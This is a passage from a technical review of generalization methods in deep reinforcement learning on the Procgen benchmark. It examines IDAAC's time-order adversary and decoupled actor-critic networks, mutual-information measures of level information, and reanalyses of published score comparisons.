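The adversary may also have little to remove in DAAC, which already stops the critic's gradient from training the encoder to track the number of steps remaining. In the episodes that Raileanu and Fergus examined, DAAC's predicted advantages showed no clear trend over time, unlike PPO's predicted values. Adding the adversary to a PPO agent with a shared encoder would test whether it helps more when the critic's gradient reaches the features, but the published ablations do not include this version.

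The paper also does not report the discriminator's accuracy at the end of training. In the test with redrawn backgrounds, the features of both IDAAC and DAAC changed less than PPO's, and the paper does not attribute any extra robustness to the adversary.

### Where it should help

Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that hiding the number of remaining steps will not help in every problem. They expect it to help most when the agent sees only part of the environment, has a goal to reach, and faces episodes of varying length.

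The Procgen results support this only weakly. Ninja meets all three conditions and is the paper's main example, but its score did not change. Jumper, which also involves searching for a goal, did slightly worse. CoinRun and Climber improved by 0.2 and 0.5 points. The largest gain was in Plunder, a shooting game with no destination to reach. Plunder shows a countdown timer on the screen, and the penalty may have kept the policy from relying on it, but no experiment tested this explanation.

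The researchers also tested IDAAC on three simulated control tasks, two with a pole on a cart and one with a ball and cup. Each episode used a random background video from a list. The best adversarial weight for these tasks was 0.1, a hundred times the value for Procgen. DAAC and IDAAC clearly outperformed PPO, PPG and a data augmentation method, but the researchers do not report how much the adversary contributed.

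The larger weight is surprising because episodes in these tasks normally have a fixed length, so the number of remaining steps doesn't depend on which video is playing. One possible explanation is that a moving background helps the discriminator put frames in order, so the penalty directly trains the encoder to ignore the background, which it wouldn't do if the background were still. The penalty could also do harm in the task of swinging the pole up from a hanging position, because the pole's angle reveals whether a frame is early or late and the policy needs that angle.

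### Later methods

*DRIBO* (2021) takes nearly the opposite approach. It trains an encoder on sequences of screens to keep information that helps predict how the game unfolds and discard details that differ between altered views of the same sequence. Its features can therefore include the number of remaining steps, which IDAAC is designed to hide. The paper reports that DRIBO outperformed IDAAC on some Procgen games, so hiding the remaining steps does not seem necessary for good generalization. However, the two methods differ in many other ways, including DRIBO's use of altered images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the order penalty.

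Later researchers have mostly used IDAAC as a complete algorithm or gone back to DAAC. Zisselman and colleagues combined IDAAC with their own exploration method and outperformed earlier methods on Procgen. Because IDAAC includes separate networks as well as the adversary, their results do not show whether the adversary contributed. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used DAAC, which lacks the order discriminator, as a baseline on eight games with 500 hard training levels each.

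## Measuring how much a policy knows about its level

Scores on unseen levels show whether an invariance method works, but not whether it does so by keeping the policy from identifying the level. To investigate this, Garcin and colleagues measured the level information in the features of trained Procgen agents, some with a shared encoder and some with separate ones.

Level information is the drop in uncertainty about the level once the features are known:

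$$I(Z;L)=H(L)-H(L\mid Z)$$

H(L) is the uncertainty about the level before the features are known, which is ln 200, or about 5.3 nats, for 200 equally common levels. H(L | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. If the features always narrow the possibilities to 20 equally likely levels, the remaining uncertainty is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, so the features carry about 2.3 nats of information about the level. Features that identify the level exactly carry all 5.3 nats.

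### Counting neighbors

An exact calculation would require the probability of every feature vector in every level. One could divide the feature space into boxes and count the frames from each level in each box, but with hundreds of features nearly all the boxes would be empty. Nearest-neighbor methods instead adapt the size of the box to the data, as *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) explains. Garcin and colleagues used one that Kraskov and colleagues published in 2004 and that Ross (2014) extended, in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, to pairs like a level number and a feature vector. It works as follows:

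1. Take one frame and find its *k* nearest neighbors, by distance between feature vectors, among the other frames from the same level.
2. Count the frames from any level that are at least as close as the farthest of those *k*. Call this number *m*.
3. Do this for every frame and average the results:

$$\hat I(Z;L)=\psi(N)+\psi(k)-\big\langle\psi(N_l)+\psi(m)\big\rangle$$

N is the total number of frames, N_l is the number from the same level as the chosen frame, and the angle brackets denote the average. The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

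Suppose there are 4,000 frames, 20 from each level, and *k* is 3. If each level's frames form a separate cluster, a frame's three nearest neighbors from the same level are also its three nearest overall, so *m* is 3 and the estimate is 5.3 nats. If *m* is typically 30, one neighbor in ten shares the frame's level, and the estimate is 2.9 nats. If the features are unrelated to the level, it takes roughly 600 neighbors to find three from the same level, and the estimate is close to zero.

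Garcin and colleagues also set *k* to 3, and sampled 4,096 frames at the end of training, or about 20 per level.

### How the estimates can err

The main difficulty is the number of features. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) gives two rules of thumb for how many dimensions the original Kraskov estimator can handle with N samples: a cautious limit of √(N/2) and a generous one of N/5. For 4,096 frames, these limits are 45 and 819 dimensions. The standard Procgen network's 256 features fall between them, and a raw image's 12,288 values exceed both.

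More data helps only slowly. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) bounds the bias of the Kraskov estimator by a quantity proportional to N^(−1/d), where *N* is the number of samples and *d* is the total number of dimensions. Halving this bound takes about 1,000 times as much data in 10 dimensions and 2²⁵⁶ times as much in 256. The bound describes the worst case, and features that vary in only a few directions should need much less data.

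Repeated values can also cause bias. *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (2017) shows that when a variable mixes repeated values with continuous ones, the Kraskov estimator stays biased no matter how large the sample is. Procgen features may have this mixture, because every episode on a level starts with the same screen.

The estimates also depend on the scale of the features, although the true amount of level information does not. Suppose most features describe the situation, such as an enemy ahead, and one feature with very small values encodes the level. A frame's nearest neighbors will then show similar situations from many levels, and the estimate will be low. The policy's output layer could still use the small feature by giving it a large weight. An adversary that only shrank this feature would therefore appear to have removed the level information.

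Garcin and colleagues found broadly the same results with other values of *k* and other measures of distance. But they also found that the method sometimes underestimates the information in raw images, making the features appear to contain more information than the images they came from, which is impossible.

A classifier is a useful check because its loss gives a lower bound on how much information the features carry about the level, and because it can give small features large weights. In *DRED*, a paper on how to choose training levels, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on the features of PPO agents and tested it on separate play. It picked the correct level out of 200 in 49% of frames, about 100 times as often as guessing would, and gave an average estimate of 3.3 nats of level information.

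### A ceiling on the generalization gap

Garcin and colleagues (2025) connect level information to generalization with a bound:

$$\text{generalization gap}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2D^{2}\,I(Z;L)}{|L|}}$$

Here Z is the policy's features, |L| is the number of training levels, and D is chosen so that every value lies within D/2 of zero. For 200 levels and features that identify the level exactly, this gives

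$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times5.3}{200}}\;D\approx0.23\,D$$

In a game that awards either 10 points or none, D is 20 and the largest possible gap would be 4.6 points. If the policy had no information about its level, there could be no gap.

If the upper bound is correct, a policy with little information about its level must have a small gap. A policy with a lot of this information could also have a small gap, because it can ignore some of its features. Reducing the information would therefore lower the bound but not necessarily the gap. Because the bound depends on the square root of the information, a 20% reduction would lower it by only about 11%. The bound also doesn't concern the score itself, so a policy with no gap can still play badly.

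The bound also has a more basic problem. Its proof uses a bound from Bertran and colleagues that concerns the whole set of training levels, but Garcin and colleagues substitute the information that features carry about the current level. Bertran and colleagues adapted their bound from Xu and Raginsky (2017), *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*.

The substitution fails when there is only one training level. The level is then known in advance, so I(Z;L) is ln 1, or zero, and the bound allows no generalization gap. But the agents that Justesen and colleagues trained on a single Zelda-like level had a large gap. The bound can also fail with 200 levels. In Heist, which pays 10 points or nothing, the PPO agents in *DRED* averaged 8.0 on training levels and 2.9 on unseen ones, a gap of 5.1, which exceeds the bound's maximum of 4.6.

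The information term in Xu and Raginsky's result can be far greater than 5.3 nats. If training only picked the best of 1,000 policies fixed in advance, this term could not exceed ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and their formula would limit the expected gap to 1.3 points in a 10-point game with 200 levels. But if one could recover from a neural network's weights which 200 of Procgen's roughly two billion seeds it had trained on, the term would exceed 3,000 nats. The limit would then be over 25 points, more than the largest possible gap in a 10-point game. *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) notes that the term can be infinite for deterministic algorithms.

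The figure of 0.23D is therefore not a real guarantee. Whether level information is a useful measure depends on how well it tracks the gap in experiments.

### Level information and test scores

Garcin and colleagues provide some evidence on this in *DRED*, which compares several rules for choosing which of the 200 training levels an agent plays next. One rule favored levels where the critic's error was high. A critic that predicts a level's values almost perfectly has probably memorized it, so this rule shifts practice away from memorized levels. Another rule directly favored levels that were hard for the classifier to identify. The scores below are percentages of the uniform agent's score on unseen levels, averaged over 16 games with five runs each.

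| Levels chosen for training | Level information (nats) | Classifier accuracy | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 3.31 | 49.0% | 153.1 | 100.0 |
| High critic error first | 2.61 | 35.0% | 170.4 | 130.3 |
| Hard to identify first | 2.00 | 19.2% | 113.1 | 97.0 |

The last rule reduced level information the most. It also cut the performance gap between training and unseen levels from 53 points to 16, but only by making agents worse on their training levels, since they did no better on unseen ones.

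Across all games and rules, level information and the gap had a correlation of 0.6. Part of this correlation probably reflects differences between games, since some have levels that are both easier to recognize and harder to generalize from. Within a single game, one can change without a matching change in the other. Favoring high critic error raised level information in Heist, Jumper, Leaper, Maze and Dodgeball, but the average score on unseen levels also rose in all five games, and the gap changed by no more than 0.4 points.

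### Why zero is often out of reach

In the assembly-line example of Garcin and colleagues, even the ideal policy features, "accept" and "reject", reveal something about the level if some levels have more defective parts than others. Suppose there are two equally common levels, with 20% defective parts in one and 50% in the other. A "reject" then comes from the second level five times out of seven. With h(p) for the uncertainty about an event of probability *p*, the level information is

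$$I(Z;L)=h(0.35)-\tfrac12\big[h(0.2)+h(0.5)\big]\approx0.65-0.60=0.05\ \text{nats}$$

The general result follows from the definition, since level information is zero only if every feature value is equally common in every level.

Any penalty that requires features to be indistinguishable between levels would therefore make the policy worse, and in this example we can calculate by how much. If the features have the same distribution in both levels, a policy that uses only those features must reject the same share of parts in both. The correct share is 20% in the first level and 50% in the second, so the policy misclassifies at least 15% of parts on average, whatever share it rejects.

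A milder penalty would compare only screens where the same action is correct. The ideal features would already satisfy it, since they represent all "reject" screens the same way, whichever level they come from. However, the correct action is unknown during training, so the penalty would have to rely on the policy's choices, which may be wrong.

A policy may need to carry little information about its level. Procgen has 15 actions, so features that encode only the best action can carry at most ln 15, or 2.7 nats, and far less if the mix of best actions is similar across levels. *DRED* used a classifier and found at least 3.3 nats on average and 4.8 in Miner, so ordinary PPO agents store more than the best actions require.

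But a network may be unable to learn such compact features. In Maze, where the agent cannot ignore the layout, the classifier identified the correct level more than 60% of the time under every rule for choosing levels.

### Level-specific and level-independent information

Since some level information is unavoidable, it matters what else the features store. Garcin and colleagues split the features' information about the return V into a level-independent part, I(Z;V | L), and a level-specific part, I(Z;L) − I(Z;L | V). The same formula works for any other quantity, such as the next screen. The table shows the split for three simple cases, each with two equally common levels and a return that is either high or low. The amounts are in nats.

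| What the features encode | What determines the return | Total | Level-independent | Level-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the goal is near | Being near the goal | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Background color, which differs between the levels | The level | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Whether the agent is on the left or right | Being near the goal, which is on the left in one level and on the right in the other | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

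The first two cases match the names. In the third, the agent's position predicts the return only in combination with the level, but the formula counts all of this information as level-independent. A high "level-independent" score therefore doesn't guarantee that the information will be useful on new levels.

Garcin and colleagues also infer that training an encoder to store more level-specific information about value increases the total information it stores about the level. This follows from the formula only if I(Z;L | V), the level information unrelated to value, stays the same. An encoder with limited capacity might discard some of that unrelated information to make room.

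### What each network stores

On Procgen, the policy and critic stored different information when they had separate encoders. The table shows how each PPO encoder differed from a shared one.

| Information in the features | Policy's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one screen to the next | +23% | −48% |
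| Whether two screens are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Most of this applies to the assembly line. The correct action for one part gives no information about the next part, but the critic needs the number of parts left, which depends on the level and falls by one at each step.

Garcin and colleagues did not find the same reduction in the policy's level information with the other algorithms they tested. The next table gives the estimated share of the screens' level information that each encoder retained, with standard errors.

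| Algorithm | Shared encoder | Policy's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.2% ± 3 | 52.3% ± 3 | 88.4% ± 2 |
| PPG | 70.0% ± 2 | 75.5% ± 2 | 81.6% ± 2 |
| DCPG | 77.6% ± 2 | 76.4% ± 2 | 81.7% ± 2 |

In PPG, separation increased the policy's share, and in DCPG it made no clear difference. Both algorithms train the policy's features to predict value, which would explain why those features resemble the critic's more closely. The exact percentages are uncertain because their denominator is the information in raw images, which the method tends to underestimate.

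The amount of training may also explain part of the PPO result. For each batch, the separate policy encoder took 8 gradient steps, the shared encoder 24 and the critic's encoder 72. Level information increases in the same order, and additional gradient steps also increased it in PPG. Training the separate policy and critic for the same number of steps would show how much of the difference comes from what each network learns to predict.

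Policies that retained less information about the level did not reliably play better. PPG outperformed PPO even though its policy features retained more of this information. Adding advantage prediction to PPG reduced the policy's share from 75.5% to 63.3% without noticeably affecting scores. Altering the training images improved PPO's scores but left the share almost unchanged, at 54.3%. By contrast, training the policy's features with MICo, the objective that arranges them by value, raised PPO's share to 84.7% and generally lowered performance.

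### How the critic shapes the data

Surprisingly, the separate policy encoder in the PPO comparison held 37% more information about the return than a shared encoder, although no value gradient reached it. The advantage estimates are the only remaining link between the policy and value networks.

Garcin and colleagues consider two explanations. The critic's estimates might lead the agent to screens that contain more information about the return, so any encoder would extract more of it. Alternatively, learning from the advantages might make the policy's encoder better at extracting this information from the same screens.

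To distinguish the explanations, they measured how much of the screens' information about return the policy's features retained. The features retained 89.3% with a shared encoder and 90.1% with separate encoders, so the encoder had not become noticeably better at extracting this information. The screens themselves contained more of it, which supports the first explanation.

Skill could produce the same pattern, since PPO with separate networks plays better, and a competent agent's returns are easier to predict from the screen than those of an agent that often dies by accident. But skill doesn't explain the results of applying MICo to the critic alone. In most cases, the screens again contained more information about the return, even though performance generally fell. Similarly, training the critic to predict the game's dynamics usually led the agent to screens that contained more information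 about its actions.

The evidence against the second explanation is weaker. Garcin and colleagues cap the shares at 100%, so an encoder that already retains about 90% has little room to improve, and a standard error of up to 4 points could hide a small change. Their figures for level information also suggest that a separate critic can make the policy's features more specific to the training levels, even though its gradients never reach them. When MICo was applied only to the critic, the share of level information in PPO's policy features rose from 52.3% to 60.4%. The screens can't explain this increase, because the agent doesn't choose which levels it plays and the level information in the screens hardly changed.

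## Comparisons on Procgen

The amount of level information in a policy's features is a poor predictor of how well the policy plays, so the main evidence for invariance methods is their scores on unseen levels. Few of those scores are comparable, because researchers used different games, numbers of training levels and amounts of training.

The broadest comparison of these methods under one protocol is in Raileanu and Fergus's 2021 IDAAC paper. It covers DAAC, IDAAC, PPG, PPO and five other methods on all 16 games, with 200 easy training levels, 25 million steps and ten runs per game. Moon and colleagues later used the same protocol for DCPG and reran DAAC and PPG alongside it.

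Most of the other methods are missing from both comparisons. Sonar and colleagues did not test invariant policy optimization on Procgen. Lee and colleagues ran DARL on eight of the games, but with four times as many steps and only three runs. The WAPPO experiments used modified games, and those with IAPE and the AND-mask used only CoinRun. Of the three families, only decoupling appears in the common table, apart from IDAAC's unusual adversary, which hides the order of time steps instead of the level.

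### The 2021 results

These are the published PPO-normalized scores, with means and standard deviations over ten runs:

| Method | What it changes | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand-FM | Passes images through a random convolutional layer | 87.6 ± 8.9 | 78.0 ± 9.0 |
| IBAC-SNI | Limits the information in the features and adds noise | 103.4 ± 8.5 | 102.9 ± 8.6 |
| Mixreg | Trains on blends of observations | 104.2 ± 3.1 | 114.6 ± 3.3 |
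| PLR | Chooses which training level to play next | 106.7 ± 5.6 | 128.3 ± 5.8 |
| UCB-DrAC | Alters images and penalizes changes in the outputs | 118.9 ± 8.0 | 139.7 ± 8.3 |
| PPG | Trains the policy's features on values in separate phases | 144.5 ± 5.7 | 152.2 ± 5.8 |
| DAAC | Uses separate policy and value networks | 131.0 ± 6.1 | 162.3 ± 6.2 |
| IDAAC | Adds the time-order adversary to DAAC | 132.2 ± 5.9 | 163.7 ± 6.1 |

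Raileanu and Fergus write that DAAC and IDAAC beat all the baselines on both training and unseen levels. Their table supports this only for unseen levels, since PPG has the highest training score by 12 points.

PLR contains no invariance term at all. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, change only the order in which the agent practices its levels. After each episode, PLR scores the level by the average size of the advantage estimates, ignoring their sign:

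$$S_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big|\hat A_t\big|$$

In PPO, this score is also the critic's average absolute error. The idea is that the error is largest on levels the agent has only partly learned, because the agent's results there keep changing. PLR ranks the levels by this score and usually picks the next one with probability proportional to (1/rank)¹⁰, which makes the top level about 1,000 times as likely as the second. For one pick in ten, it instead favors levels the agent has not played for a long time, which keeps the scores up to date.

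UCB-DrAC does use an invariance penalty, though it doesn't compare levels. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, alter each image *s* with a transformation *f*, such as a random crop or a change of colors, and maximize

$$J_{\text{PPO}}-\alpha_r\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid f(s))\big)+\big(V(s)-V(f(s))\big)^2\Big]$$

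with α_r set to 0.1. The two environments here are an image and its altered copy. They show the same moment of the same level, so the penalty usually leaves the information that the policy needs. Mirroring an image can change which action is right, but it was the most effective of the eight alterations in BossFight. The algorithm chooses among the alterations during training by favoring those that recently led to high returns, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

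The ablations of UCB-DrAC are some of the better evidence on Procgen that an invariance penalty can raise test scores:

| Version | Penalty on | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration chosen during training | Nothing | 125.9 ± 9.5 |
| Alteration chosen during training (UCB-DrAC) | Policy and value | 139.7 ± 8.4 |
| Best alteration for each game | Nothing | 131.3 ± 9.4 |
| Best alteration for each game | Value | 115.4 ± 8.5 |
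| Best alteration for each game | Policy | 126.6 ± 9.0 |
| Best alteration for each game | Policy and value | 138.1 ± 10.5 |

When the algorithm chose the alteration, adding the penalty raised the score by 13.8 points, more than three times the standard error of the difference. With the best alteration for each game, the gain was 6.8 points, or about 1.5 standard errors. The researchers picked the best alterations using test-level scores, so the scores in those four rows are somewhat inflated.

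Penalizing only the policy did no better than training on altered images without a penalty. The versions without a penalty also optimize PPO's policy objective on altered images, which the researchers consider mathematically incorrect, so some of the gain may come from fixing that error. The penalty did make behavior more uniform. When only the background changed, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the action probabilities averaged 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for agents trained on altered images without a penalty, and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC.

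### Game by game

The averages hide large differences between games. The table shows mean scores on unseen levels from the 2021 comparison, followed by their ratios to PPO's scores.

| Game | PPO | PPG | DAAC | IDAAC | PPG ÷ PPO | IDAAC ÷ PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 3.7 | 11.2 | 17.8 | 18.5 | 3.03 | 5.00 |
| Plunder | 5.2 | 14.3 | 20.7 | 23.3 | 2.75 | 4.48 |
| Dodgeball | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 1.44 | 2.00 |
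| Chaser | 3.5 | 9.8 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 2.80 | 1.94 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 1.73 | 1.57 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 47.2 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| Climber | 5.6 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 0.50 | 1.48 |
| Heist | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 1.12 | 1.40 |
| BossFight | 7.4 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 1.39 | 1.32 |
| Ninja | 5.9 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Miner | 8.4 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
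| CoinRun | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 9.4 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Jumper | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| FruitBot | 26.2 | 27.8 | 28.6 | 27.9 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Maze | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| CaveFlyer | 5.1 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 1.37 | 0.98 |

IDAAC scored higher than PPG in 11 games and lower in five. In eight of its wins, the difference exceeded the sum of the two standard deviations, with the widest margins in BigFish, Plunder and Climber. PPG won by more than that sum in StarPilot, Chaser and CaveFlyer. The differences in the other five games were too small to tell which method is better.

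On Climber, PPG scored 10.2 on the training levels, as high as any method in the comparison, but only 2.8 on unseen levels, half of PPO's score. PPG had no similar drop in the other games. The Climber result may reflect extreme overfitting, but an error in the experiment or the table could also explain it.

The strongest result for DAAC and IDAAC, which use separate networks, is that both had a smaller generalization gap than PPG in all 16 games. They usually scored lower on the training levels, where PPG beat IDAAC in ten games and tied it in three. In some games, such as Maze, the gap was smaller mainly because training scores were lower. DAAC has no adversary and still has the smaller gaps, so the adversary isn't necessary for them.

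### The choice of average

A PPO-normalized score is an average of ratios, so a game where PPO does badly can dominate the average. IDAAC's score in BigFish is five times PPO's, which adds 25 points to its average. BigFish and Plunder together account for about 61% of IDAAC's improvement over PPO.

Min-max normalization instead measures each score as a fraction of the range between a game's lowest and highest plausible scores. Cobbe and colleagues published estimates of these limits with Procgen. In the easy setting, they are 1 and 40 for BigFish and 2.5 and 64 for StarPilot. IDAAC improves on PPO by 38% of the range in BigFish, and PPG improves on PPO by 36% of the range in StarPilot. As percentages of PPO's score, these similar improvements become 400% and 90%.

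The next table gives averages recalculated from the game scores. The third column leaves out BigFish and Plunder, and the fourth leaves out each method's four highest and four lowest ratios. The last row adds a combination of UCB-DrAC and PLR that Jiang and colleagues tested with the same number of levels, steps and runs.

| Method | Published score | Recalculated, all games | Without BigFish and Plunder | Middle eight ratios | Min-max score |
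|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.31 |
| Mixreg | 114.6 | 119 | 114 | 111 | 0.37 |
| PLR | 128.3 | 134 | 120 | 117 | 0.41 |
| UCB-DrAC | 139.7 | 136 | 126 | 115 | 0.39 |
| PPG | 152.2 | 150 | 131 | 128 | 0.45 |
| DAAC | 162.3 | 169 | 130 | 129 | 0.48 |
| IDAAC | 163.7 | 176 | 134 | 133 | 0.50 |
| UCB-DrAC with PLR | 176.4 | 184 | 173 | 134 | 0.52 |

IDAAC is ahead of PPG on every measure here, but the size of its lead depends heavily on one or two games. The lead is 26 points across all the games but only 3 without BigFish and Plunder. It is clearer with min-max normalization, at 0.50 to 0.45, but more than half of that lead comes from PPG's odd result in Climber. Without that game, the normalized lead is about 0.025.

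The combination of UCB-DrAC and PLR was published before IDAAC, but Raileanu and Fergus left it out of their table. It uses one network, with no adversary and no decoupling, and matches or beats IDAAC on all these measures. Its high PPO-normalized score comes largely from Dodgeball, where it scored 10.3 and PPO scored 1.6. Without Dodgeball, the recalculated averages are 154 for the combination and 175 for IDAAC. The two methods are nearly equal on the measures that are less sensitive to extreme ratios. These results undermine the claim that IDAAC set a new record on Procgen.

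### Where 163.7 comes from

The recalculated score for IDAAC is 12 points above the published one, possibly because the two were calculated by dividing by different PPO runs. PPO's scores vary from one paper to another. On Chaser, for example, PPO scored 3.5 in the IDAAC experiments and 5.2 in the PLR experiments, so IDAAC's score of 6.8 is either 194% or 131% of PPO's, depending on which PPO score is used.

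Raileanu and Fergus evidently combined scores that were normalized by different PPO runs. Their average scores for Rand-FM, IBAC-SNI, Mixreg, PLR and UCB-DrAC match those in the 2020 paper on UCB-DrAC, which used other PPO runs. The PLR figure of 128.3 originally comes from the paper by Jiang and colleagues, and dividing PLR's scores by the PPO scores in that paper reproduces it. Dividing by the PPO scores from the IDAAC paper instead would give PLR 134.

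None of these denominators reproduces 163.7. IDAAC's scores average 176% of the PPO scores in the IDAAC paper, 171% of those in the PLR paper and 170% of those in the UCB-DrAC paper. (The last figure uses 1.7 for PPO's score in Dodgeball, on the assumption that the printed 11.7 is a misprint.) Raileanu and Fergus do not explain how they calculated 163.7, and its origin remains unclear.

The baseline scores contain other apparent errors. The IDAAC paper lists PLR's StarPilot score as 2.6 on training levels and 27.9 on unseen levels. PLR's training scores for the individual games average about 71% of PPO's, but the published average is 106.7%. In the UCB-DrAC paper, IBAC-SNI scores 9.8 on unseen Heist levels but 4.8 on training levels. Heist accounts for a quarter of IBAC-SNI's average of 102.9. Agents don't normally play twice as well on levels they have never seen, so mislabeled or misplaced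 numbers seem more likely.

### A reanalysis of the individual runs

Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, reexamined the Procgen results using individual runs of PPO, Mixreg, UCB-DrAC, PLR, PPG and IDAAC. They found that PPO-normalized scores have a "heavy-tailed distribution", so a small fraction of the games largely determines the mean. They recommend min-max normalization instead, and they prefer the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of all runs and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to extreme results than the mean and uses more of the data than the median.

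They also calculated how likely one method is to beat another on a randomly chosen game:

$$P(X>Y)=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{g=1}^{16}P(X_g>Y_g)$$

Here X_g and Y_g are the scores of randomly chosen runs of the two methods on game *g*. The measure ignores the size of a win, so a few huge ratios can't dominate it. UCB-DrAC had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating PLR, although its published average was 11 points higher. Several other improvements claimed on Procgen were only 50% to 70% likely by this measure.

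IDAAC's advantage over PPG seems to fall in the same range. If the runs on each game follow a normal distribution, the published means and standard deviations imply that IDAAC beats PPG with a probability of about 66%. For DAAC against PPG, the probability is about 64%. These values mostly average near-certain wins and near-certain losses. Between IDAAC and PPG, one method beats the other at least 95% of the time in ten of the 16 games. Running more seeds would therefore not settle which is better overall, because the answer depends on the games.

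### Reruns

DAAC's lead over PPG depends on its published score of 20.7 on Plunder, which Moon and colleagues could not reproduce: they got 5.6 with the published settings. If 5.6 replaces 20.7, DAAC's recalculated average falls from 169 to 151, almost the same as PPG's 150, and its min-max score falls from 0.48 to 0.44, slightly below PPG's 0.45.

DAAC still beats PPO when Plunder is excluded, and Garcin and colleagues' 2025 decoupled PPO also outperformed the shared-network version. The evidence that separate networks improve on ordinary PPO is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they improve on PPG. IDAAC's score of 23.3 in Plunder needs the same check, because IDAAC's advantage over PPG depends heavily on that game.

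### Stronger encoders

Since 2021, researchers have found ways to raise Procgen scores without any invariance penalty. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) gave the agent several recent frames at once, processed them with three-dimensional convolutions and made the layers wider. On a min-max scale, these changes reduced the average gap to the maximum score from 0.58 to 0.36. Their baseline was stronger than the PPO agents of 2021, so the result isn't directly comparable with those in the tables above. Jesson and Jiang consider their changes complementary to other methods of improving generalization.

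*Impoola* (Trumpp et al., 2025) made an even simpler change. The standard encoder ends with feature maps, each showing where in the image some pattern occurs. It usually flattens these maps into one long list, so the next layer learns a separate weight for every position. Impoola averages each map over all positions before passing it to the next layer. Agents with this encoder generalized better than agents with larger and more complicated ones.

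Averaging makes the features less sensitive to where things appear on the screen. This is also a kind of invariance, but it comes from the architecture rather than a loss term. The gains were largest in games where the view doesn't follow the agent. In CoinRun, Jumper, Ninja and CaveFlyer, by contrast, the agent stays in the center of the picture and the map moves around it, so there is less variation in position to ignore.

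*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) continues this line of work with more detailed images. Its agents use PPO with a single network for policy and value, and they collect data as in the 2021 experiments, with 64 parallel games and 256 steps per batch. One difference is the discount factor, which is 0.99 instead of 0.999. According to the argument for decoupling, this should make sharing more harmful. With the lower factor, the opening screens of the two Ninja levels from Raileanu and Fergus's example have these values:

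$$10\times0.99^{24}\approx7.86,\qquad 10\times0.99^{50}\approx6.05$$

The values now differ by 1.8 points instead of 0.25, so the critic gains much more from recognizing the level. Decoupling the networks might therefore help these agents more than it helped the agents of 2021. But the better encoder may already capture what the policy needs, in which case decoupling would add little.

### More data and other algorithms

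Another recent approach is to collect far more data between updates. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal et al., 2026) studies why PPO often stops improving well below the best possible score. It treats each round of data collection and training as one step of a noisy optimization process. If the policy changes too much in response to a small, noisy sample, it bounces around a good solution instead of settling on it.

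They tested this on 512 generated robot bodies. After learning had stalled, strengthening the penalty for moving away from earlier policies made the agent start improving again immediately, and weakening it returned performance to the lower plateau. Running more games in parallel also helps, because it reduces noise and makes the policy change less relative to the data. They recommend keeping the learning rate and minibatch size fixed and taking more gradient steps per batch. With more than a million parallel games, their agents kept improving for a trillion steps in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics environment.

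This approach doesn't fit the standard Procgen protocol, because a million games running for 256 steps each would produce 256 million steps in one batch, ten times the whole training budget. With 200 levels, each level would supply about 1.3 million steps per batch instead of 82, which would remove most of the sampling noise that makes penalties on individual levels impractical. However, anyone able to run a million games at once could also give each game its own level. In the original Procgen experiments, training on 10,000 levels closed most of the generalization gap, so an invariance penalty would have little of the gap left to reduce.

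Liu and colleagues used a smaller version of this setup in 2026. They ran 200 game instances in parallel, each permanently assigned one level, so every batch contained the same number of steps from every level. This would suit a test of level-based penalties, because no level would be missing from a batch. But half of their levels came from the hard setting, and they report final scores for each game on the training levels, so those scores can't be compared with the 2021 results on unseen levels.

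Value-based learning also complicates the case for keeping value gradients out of the policy's features. In Q-learning, the agent picks the action with the highest predicted return, so there is no separate policy to shield from these gradients, and the prediction error is the main training signal for the encoder. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports competitive results on Procgen. Its method stabilizes the predictions by limiting how errors feed back into the targets, combining several estimates of the return and preventing a few weights from growing much larger than the rest. These results suggest that value errors don't always make features too specific to the training levels.

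### Do invariance terms still help?

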